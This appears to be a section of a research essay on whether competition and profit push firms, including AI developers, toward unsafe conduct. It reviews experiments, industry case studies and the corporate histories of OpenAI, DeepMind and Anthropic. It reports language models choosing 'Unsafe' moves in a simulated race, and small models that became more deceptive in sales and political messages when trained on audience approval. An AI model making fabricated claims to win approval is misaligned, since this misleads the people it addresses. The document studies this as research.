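The argument over the mice shows how much can depend on the design of one experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. The organisers randomly selected 50 of the 95 teams that submitted a design, and 45 of these delivered working software. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 people recruited on Prolific to one of the 45 designs, and to a version with or without competition.

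In one design, people solved puzzles, reported their own scores and earned 10 pence for each correct answer they claimed. Those in the competitive version earned another 70 pence if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another, the best of 25 people at a dull computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, the only rewards for doing well were symbolic medals, and people could then add to or take away from other players' money.

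Averaged over all the designs, competition made people behave slightly less morally. The effect was about 0.085 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If one person were picked at random from those with competition and one from those without it, the competitor would be the less moral of the two about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

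Results often differed between designs. Seven or eight of the 45, depending on the method of analysis, gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, and two gave such evidence that it made behaviour better. The rest were unclear. With about 400 people per design, chance alone would produce some differences, but the true effects also varied between designs, by about 1.6 times the typical sampling error of a single design. A team that ran only one of these experiments could easily have found, and honestly reported, either a moderate harm or a moderate benefit.

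In 26 of the 45 designs, bad behaviour helps a person win, as in the puzzle contest. These designs are the most relevant to AI companies. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between them and the others, but the comparison has little statistical power because each group is small. The average effect is also somewhat uncertain. It was not significant among the half of the designs that the teams rated highest, and it shrank to about 0.065 when the researchers excluded four designs in which people had dropped out of the two versions at different rates.

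### Language models in a race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the race experiment, seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The share for people was 56%.

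A model can match the human average without playing the way people do. Pham and colleagues used software to look for common patterns of play and found eleven, though about 13% of the players' records fitted none of them, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's. People used all eleven patterns, while nearly all the games of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two, both of which began with both players choosing Safe.

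Some models responded to the risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, while GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time with every cap. Neither of the two models that Pham and colleagues tested with three, four or five copies in the race became steadily more reckless as rivals were added. The game's payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is weak evidence about market structure.

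Pham and colleagues told some models what attitude to risk their company's executive had. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a measured taste for risk predicted almost nothing. A single line of instructions could therefore determine whether a company's AI agent makes such decisions cautiously or recklessly.

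It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for only one model, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. A low share of Unsafe choices is therefore not good evidence that a model cares about safety, or even that it understands the race.

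### Training models to win customers

The race experiments include an option labelled Unsafe, but a company that rewards whatever sells can also end up with a harmful product that nobody chose. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small, freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

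For each product, candidate or story, the training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two messages.
2. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by another AI model with different personalities, chose the one they preferred.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the majority's favourite. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

They then compared the trained models with the originals on new material and used a third AI model to look for false claims. These are the results for the version that included the comments:

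| Job | Model | How often the trained model beat the original | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model told customers that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, it reported the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, false claims became more common in five of the six cases. Populist campaign language also increased, which El and Zou count as a harm, though a voter might disagree.

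The headline figures make the results look stronger than they are. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%.

Greater success did not always come with more deception. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less honest without selling noticeably better. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, sex and income. The trained models still won more often, and misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased, but false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average.

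To check whether the gains would carry over to real people, El and Zou showed human judges pairs of sales pitches written by Llama before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the simulated result. But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so the test did not measure how buyers react after discovering a false claim, for example by returning a watch case that isn't silicone or leaving a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise fabricated claims, which might reduce the problem.

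El and Zou attribute their results to market competition, but both messages came from the same model, and the experiment included no rival company. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train a model in the same way. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of rewarding only sales or attention than about the effects of having more competitors. They also suggest that good intentions have to be part of the training target, since instructing the model to be honest was not enough.

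Companies can set limits on this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. Companies have also tuned real products for engagement, and those products had far larger audiences than El and Zou's twenty simulated readers.

### From pocket money to billions

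Participants in most of these experiments had little money at stake. Players in the AI race earned £2 for turning up and a bonus of at most £5, and the Zurich students could gain at most 20 francs by giving up a patient's surgery. Higher stakes could make people greedier, but could also make them think harder and worry more about the harm. None of these studies varied the stakes enough to tell which effect would be stronger at the scale of a company.

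Huber and colleagues' participants differed from the heads of AI companies. Of the participants, 39% were students, and all of them competed online against strangers. The head of an AI company has lawyers, a board and a public reputation, and knows the heads of rival companies personally. They also rose to the job through years of competition, which may have favoured ambitious or confident people. Experiments with volunteers are useful for showing whether something like replacement logic can affect people's choices at all, because researchers can assign people to different situations at random, but they are a poor guide to how strong the effect would be in a boardroom.

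The small average effect that Huber and colleagues found is evidence against one version of the structural account, in which competition quickly corrupts whoever takes part. It is much weaker evidence about constraint and selection, because the stakes were low. Participants who refused to cheat lost 70 pence and could not go bankrupt, whereas a developer that holds back may lose the funding for its next model.

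A race also depends more on its least careful member than on its average one. In the Zurich experiment, about 41% of people would give up the surgery for 10 francs or less when they decided once. If five companies each had a leader drawn at random from the participants, the chance that at least one would take the money would be about 93%. The share among chief executives could be much lower or higher than among Zurich students. But at any given share, adding companies makes it more likely that at least one is willing to go fast, even if competition has not changed anybody's morals.

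## What competition and profit did in other industries

The volunteers in those experiments risked small sums. A New York garage that fails a customer's car in a pollution test risks losing years of repair work, because the customer can go elsewhere next time. Researchers can't assign garages to towns at random, so they have to find comparisons that separate the effect of competition from other differences between cities and villages.

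### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to run yearly emissions tests and fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the years studied, so garages can't attract drivers with a cheaper test. Drivers want a pass, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say in which garage they choose. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other sites between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

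Each extra rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, each extra rival led to a pass for roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The result held when the researchers compared cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same area.

Garages with many competitors nearby might still differ in some other way, so Bennett and colleagues looked at sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These sites have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby.

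The researchers also compared older and newer cars, because the state's rules made it harder to fake a pass on newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the memory of the car's computer, but this leaves some of its self-checks blank until someone has driven the car for a while. The state accepted two blank checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. Competition corrupted the test only where cheating was easy, so a small technical change limited the corruption without relying on the mechanics' honesty.

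New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. About 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year, which means many were struggling to survive. This fits the argument from constraint, that firms with the least to fall back on give in to competitive pressure first.

Still, competition accounts for only part of the cheating. Studies of an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Each extra rival added one car in 100, which is small by comparison, although the first rival had about three times the average effect.

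### Sweden tries to remove the temptation

One remedy would be to stop testers from selling repairs. Sweden did this when it ended the state monopoly on car inspections. Inspection companies there may do nothing but inspect cars, and they set their own prices. Parliament expected prices to fall and road safety standards to stay high, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021).

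Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million Swedish car inspections between 2010 and 2015. They compared each station with itself as the number of rivals changed, and used the size of the local population to predict how many rivals it would have. One more competitor raised the chance that a given car would pass by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points. That is larger than the New York figure, but the two studies define local markets differently, so the estimates aren't directly comparable.

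A simple model in Habte (2018), *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, shows why leniency can be profitable even without repairs. Owners must pay for a second inspection if their car fails, so those who compare stations by expected total cost see strict stations as more expensive. When more stations are nearby, each has to offer a better deal, and one way is to fail fewer cars.

A higher pass rate could also mean that stations had stopped failing sound cars, which would be an improvement. The New York evidence is stronger on this point because it shows how stations cheated.

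Competition also helped Swedish drivers in some ways. Stations with more rivals stayed open longer and were more likely to open at weekends. Habte estimates that the shorter journeys after the monopoly ended were worth about 100 kronor to the average customer.

AI customers are sometimes in the same position as drivers who take their cars to a garage for inspection. A strict safeguard delays a company that wants its AI agent to finish a job without interruption, while the harm from a lax one falls on strangers. The comparison is imperfect because garages judge other people's cars, whereas frontier developers judge their own models.

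Volkswagen also tested its own product, and fitted its cars with devices that could detect laboratory tests and change how the car ran. A study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* compared car makers' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the number of similar models available to buyers. Cheating was more common where competition was fiercer. The study relies on a statistical model of one industry and lacks the natural checks available in New York, so it is weaker evidence that competition causes cheating.

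Rivalry can have this effect without profit. Bennett and colleagues cite work by Snyder (2010) on non-profit liver transplant centres in the United States, which exaggerated how ill their patients were by putting relatively healthy ones in intensive care to move them up the waiting list. This happened most often in areas with many competing centres. Because the centres copied one another, the livers went to much the same patients as they would have if everyone had been honest. Armstrong's teams also gained no advantage over one another when they all cut safety, but the transplant centres' race did little harm to patients.

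### A third credit rating agency

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. An agency therefore has a reason to please the borrower, but also a reason to be strict, because borrowers won't pay for grades that investors don't trust.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded from the late 1990s. In real estate, Fitch's average share of corporate bond ratings rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but among airlines, shipping and trucking firms it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences between industries to study how Moody's and S&P responded to Fitch's growth.

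Their ratings became more generous where Fitch grew more. A typical difference in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) went with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, companies with risky ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safe ratings when Fitch's share was low, and 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

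Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations. Fitch did not grow faster in industries that were borrowing more or earning more. Company accounts predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, so those industries had not become harder to judge. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid, so borrowers could not shop around for the most favorable rating.

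The preferred explanation is reputation. An agency that refuses to inflate a client's rating loses a fee now but protects its later income. A new rival reduces that later income, so the agency has less reason to protect it. If the same holds for AI, a developer that expects large, secure profits for years has more reason to protect its reputation than one that expects to lose customers to a rival soon.

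Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They also measured competition by Fitch's share, but they corrected for hidden differences between industries in another way and found no relation between that share and ratings. The result depends heavily on how researchers handle those differences, because there are only a couple of dozen broad industries to compare.

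Evidence from other countries tends to support Becker and Milbourn. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies' Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022) describes a study of 26 countries between 1994 and 2019, in which the big agencies rated companies more strictly where they had a larger market share. Strict ratings are not always accurate, though. A cleaner test comes from South Korea, where agencies estimate the fair price of bonds for financial institutions. *Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting* (Aobdia, Kim and Stice, 2024) found that these estimates became more inflated after a new agency entered the market. The inflation was worse for bonds that nobody traded, because there was no market price to check the estimates against.

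Competition among credit rating agencies had mixed effects on their ratings of governments. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

But regulators can also make credit rating agencies too cautious. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings, while their downgrades became less informative. Similarly, punishing AI developers only for accidents could lead to models that refuse more harmless requests without catching more dangerous ones.

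### Who pays the inspector

All of this evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the competition at random. A study in the Indian state of Gujarat did randomise a change in how inspectors were paid.

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. An auditor may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and can lose its licence for false reports. But the factories chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (under $500) on average, usually less than a proper audit cost. At that price, some auditors probably never took the measurements.

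Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They left half under the old system. For the other half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
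- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. This is the strongest evidence in any of these industries for the structural account, because the auditors and factories were the same under both systems.

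The factories' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. We can't tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, since every factory in the new system got all of them.

Developers that hire their own outside testers are in the same position as the factories, and the 2026 audit proposals raise the question of who would choose and pay the auditors. But a second technician can check a pollution reading within weeks, whereas two experts testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon may disagree, with no measurement to settle the question. The factories also faced a regulator that already fined and closed plants, and an honest report on an AI model would achieve much less if nobody had the power to act on it.

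### A change of owner

If replacing one actor changes little, a new owner should make little difference to a business whose market and rules stay the same. American nursing homes are a good test because most were already run for profit. Private equity funds have bought many of these homes. Such funds buy companies with investors' and borrowed money and aim to sell them at a gain within a few years. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that researchers could separate the effect of private equity ownership from the effect of the profit motive in general by comparing these homes with others run for profit. Funds bought both independent homes and chains, so the researchers could also allow for the effects of chain membership.

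*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patient deaths by 11%, meaning there were about 111 deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. The homes also employed fewer nurses and complied less with care standards. Private equity homes ended up with healthier patients, so comparing raw death rates would have been misleading. The paper corrected for this by using the distance between patients and homes. People tend to choose a home nearby, so the kind of owner they get depends partly on where they happen to live. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and may be wrong for others.

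This result counts against a strong version of the structural account, because the type of owner made a difference under the same rules. It doesn't show that private equity managers are less kind, since a fund that plans to sell in a few years gains more from cutting nurses than an owner who expects to run the home for decades. For AI developers, it suggests looking at when investors want their money back as well as how many rivals there are. But nursing home patients are often too ill to judge their care or move, whereas a business that buys access to an AI model can change supplier.

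Health insurance tests the move from non-profit to for-profit directly. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers that became for-profit in 11 American states. Premiums rose after the change in places where the insurer had a large share of the market, and its rivals raised theirs too. An earlier version of the study, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *For vs not for profit insurers*, put the rise at about 13% where the insurer had more than a fifth of the market and at roughly zero elsewhere. Dafny found no sign that quality improved, though she did not measure it directly, according to the passages in PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*

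Competition protected customers in this case. A small for-profit insurer that raised its prices would have lost customers to its competitors, because anyone can compare premiums. Although the motive changed everywhere, it did visible damage only where the insurer had enough market power to raise prices.

Another study of the same kind of change, *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?* (Lieber, 2017), found that the share of people without insurance had fallen by 9%, or 1.4 percentage points, five years after a Blue Cross insurer became for-profit. Groups that public policy often tries to help did not lose coverage. However, insurers became choosier about whom they covered, so the sickest people may have been worse off. Dafny found that enrolment in Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, rose where premiums did, so the two studies are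 compatible if some of the newly insured joined Medicaid.

These studies predict that an AI developer that gives up non-profit control will raise prices if it dominates its market and otherwise change them little. They can't predict the effect on safety, because an insurer's mistakes rarely hurt people who aren't its customers, while an AI developer's can.

### Where rivalry raised quality

Becker and Milbourn warn against applying their result to every market in which reputation matters. They cite research finding that more competition had good effects among equity analysts, who recommend which shares to buy. They also cite a study of insurance company ratings, which became more informative when S&P entered the market against a single incumbent, A.M. Best. Habte cites evidence that published quality scores gave hospital providers a reason to improve care, and a stronger reason where competition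 was fiercer.

| Market | Who pays | Who suffers from a mistake | When a mistake shows | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests in New York | Driver | Everyone who breathes the air | Almost never, for a single car | More cars pass that should fail |
| Corporate bond ratings | Company being rated | Investors | Often years later | More generous ratings in one study, no change in another |
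| Share recommendations | Investors, indirectly | Investors | Soon, as forecasts are short-term | Positive |
| Hospital care with published scores | Patients and their insurers | Patients | When the scores come out | Better care |
| Opening hours of Swedish inspection stations | Driver | Driver | At once | Longer hours |

Competition improved what paying customers could see and cared about. The Swedish inspection stations are the clearest case because competition made the same companies, in the same years, more convenient for drivers and more lenient when inspecting their cars. This matches the theory that companies in a market lose business for harming their customers but not for harming outsiders.

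Repeat customers, often considered a safeguard, helped only when their interests matched the public's. A garage's regular customers rewarded it for passing their cars, so their loyalty made cheating more profitable.

Airlines have strong reasons to prevent crashes, which kill their own customers and crew, make headlines within hours, and lead to public investigations. After the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, flying continued to become safer while airlines competed hard on price. But all airlines had to meet the same safety rules, so none could simply skip inspections to save money. Price competition and safety can therefore coexist under common rules, but this case does not show what would have happened without them.

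Car buyers can't tell in a showroom how a car will behave in a collision. The American government has published crash test results since the late 1970s, so buyers can compare models. Published test scores could help people compare AI models in the same way, as long as companies can't train or tune a model to do well only on the test. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests this way, using devices that lowered its cars' emissions during testing. Crash ratings work best for the people inside the car, since pedestrians don't choose which cars other people buy.

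All these studies also relied on failures common enough to count. An extra garage changed the result of about seven tests in every 10,000, and Bennett and colleagues could detect that only because they had 28 million tests. Frontier developers together release a few dozen major models a year, and each company makes only a few large decisions about safety. Competition could affect those decisions far more than it affected New York's garages and still be statistically undetectable. The remaining way to look for its effect is to follow the companies' decisions one by one.

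## Company histories: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, all made early promises about safety, and their leaders looked for unusual legal structures to protect those promises. If incentives determine what a company does, such promises should give way once they become expensive, whoever is in charge, but if character does, the result should depend on who leads the company.

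Comparing the three companies can't isolate a cause, because they differ in founders, investors, legal form and timing all at once. They also aren't independent cases, since OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's lead in AI and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The comparison can still rule out explanations that don't fit the dates.

### DeepMind asks Google for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. They sold it to Google four years later for a reported £400 million, on the understanding that Google would set up an ethics board and keep the technology out of military use. Google never published the names of the board's members.

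Selling to Google let DeepMind pay for researchers and chips it could not have afforded alone. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off about £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders had meanwhile spent years negotiating for more autonomy, as Olson reported in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). One idea was to adopt a legal structure like those of non-profit groups, because the founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021.

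Ownership explains that refusal better than competition does. Google had paid for the laboratory for seven years, and the founders could not leave with it unless somebody else paid. In 2021 Google's search business had no serious challenger, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. But the founders had chosen to sell, and Hassabis chose to stay. He may have come to think Google was a good place for the work, or cared more about resources than independence. Records of the talks would help to settle this, especially if they showed that another funder had offered to support an independent DeepMind.

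Competition fits later events better. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-signed the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. That reason is consistent both with pressure from rivals and with a sincere change of mind about the military.

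### OpenAI looks for money

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. The same replacement logic that Falk and Szech saw in their market experiments helped to start OpenAI. That December Altman, Musk and others launched it as a non-profit laboratory that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015).

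Four years later, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. It set up a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and the charity would receive anything above that. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the cap removed the temptation to "capture value without bound" by releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

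Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* puts Microsoft's total investment since 2019 at $13 billion, while The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts it at more than $100 billion. The larger figure probably includes data centres.

The structural explanation is strong here, because even Musk, the co-founder who later sued OpenAI over the change, had seen the need for money. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that he agreed in 2018 that the laboratory would probably have to seek major investors for a for-profit arm. A different leader would probably have looked for investors too, though perhaps not on the same terms. Private papers are the best evidence of motive,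 because people write them before they need a defence. Musk's lawsuit made some public, including the work journals of another co-founder, Greg Brockman. Greed would be a better explanation if such papers showed that the founders wanted a for-profit company before they knew what the computing would cost.

### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. Keeping that promise would have required OpenAI to leave the race when it was most dangerous.

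Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. In the nearest passage, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also commits to being open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he does not explain why he left out the promise.

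The promise required no sacrifice in 2018, when OpenAI had little to sell and AGI looked distant. By April 2026, keeping it might soon have meant losing the company's lead. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported that a funding round in May valued Anthropic above OpenAI, and *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August. A leader driven by either ambition or fear would have dropped the promise at that point.

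Altman's argument suggests a sincere reason. He writes that the worse future is one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and he had earlier described AGI on his blog as a "ring of power" that nobody should hold. Someone who believes this would not want to help one rival finish first. Early drafts of the principles could distinguish between these explanations if they showed whether the promise was ever included and when it was removed.

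Changes to OpenAI's mission statement have attracted more attention than they deserve. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal of "safely" with the move to a for-profit company. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the yearly versions and found that the 2024 version was a single sentence saying the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The 2018 Charter defines the mission in almost the same words, also without "safely", although OpenAI promised "safe and beneficial AGI" later in the document.

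### Five days in November 2023

The charity's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive of the company it controlled, and on 17 November 2023 four directors dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive after five days, during which OpenAI had two interim chief executives, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

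Altman's removal from OpenAI is the nearest the industry has come to testing what happens if one person is replaced, and it was reversed within a week. The board kept its legal powers throughout but could not make the staff stay. The Harvard chapter on amoral drift argues that employees with shares and a partner with computing power could overrule a board that had neither. The staff may also have signed the letter threatening to leave out of loyalty to Altman, or because the directors would not explain themselves. It would help to know whether recruits with few shares signed as readily as people who stood to make millions.

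The crisis is much weaker evidence that profit defeated safety. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that a law firm's review had traced Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Musk's 2026 trial produced more evidence about Altman's honesty. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Musk's lawyers questioned Altman about a statement in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described him as saying one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Altman repeatedly said that he had not seen former employees' testimony. Asked whether he was honest, he said "I believe so", and then changed his answer to yes.

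Musk's lawyers picked this evidence to win a case, so it gives only one side. Even if all of it is true, it explains why the directors dismissed Altman, but not why they had to take him back.

### What the attorneys general insisted on

OpenAI kept its cap on returns until doing so put a large amount of funding at risk. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The selection argument implies that unusual structures will give way under this kind of financial pressure.

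OpenAI had also planned to end the charity's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. When OpenAI completed the change in October, the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation without a cap. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist. Under conditions set by the attorneys general, the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on questions of safety.

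The same people ran OpenAI throughout, and they gave up the cap on investors' returns but kept the charity in control. Investors wanted the cap gone. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former employees and academics, defended it, but the signatories had no power to keep it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could go to court, insisted that the charity stay in control. The safety committee's power will be hard to judge until the committee tries to stop a release that investors are waiting for.

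Altman received no shares in the restructuring, which counts against the simplest greed explanation, that he wanted OpenAI stock. But he owns stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, such as Reddit, and power or fame could still have motivated him.

Musk asked a federal court to reverse the restructuring, remove Altman and award as much as $150 billion in damages. In May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI therefore won without any ruling on whether it had broken its founding promise. Musk said he would appeal. An antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money was still open, according to SFist.

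The history of Musk's own company, xAI, is better evidence about incentives than the verdict is. He set it up as a public benefit corporation in 2023, and it gave up that status in 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, as CNBC reported in 2025. Musk and OpenAI accused each other of bad faith, yet both xAI and OpenAI loosened the legal structures that were supposed to restrain them.

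### OpenAI puts off its public offering

In January 2026 OpenAI's executives worried that Anthropic would go public first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*. Anthropic filed a confidential draft for its IPO on 1 June, and OpenAI announced its own a week later. Altman told staff that the faster AI seemed likely to start improving itself, the better it might be to delay the IPO, but that the company's need for computing power could push it to list sooner, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO*.

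In August OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. In September Altman said it would be ill-advised to go public at that moment because of the safety problems. By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. It had also cut a private fundraising plan from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) attributes the cuts to weaker investor interest than the company had expected.

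Safety can't be the whole reason for the delay, since Friar had mentioned 2027 weeks before Altman's remark. Altman may still have meant what he said, but his sincerity would be easier to judge if OpenAI had postponed a sale that investors were eager to join.

### Anthropic's founders describe the trap

Seven former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has since denied that they left because of the Microsoft deal or because they objected to selling products. He says they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to do so and wanted to pursue their own vision.

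All seven co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022). Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model will improve on average, which helps them justify the expense, but they can't predict which abilities it will gain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 8% of three-digit additions right with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 80% with 175 billion. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to build and release models before anybody knows what they can do.

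Anthropic trained the first version of Claude that spring and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and in March 2023 Anthropic released Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding Claude back had not stopped OpenAI, as the two-firm model predicts when speed matters most. Anthropic's founders had described this incentive in print before the company acted on it.

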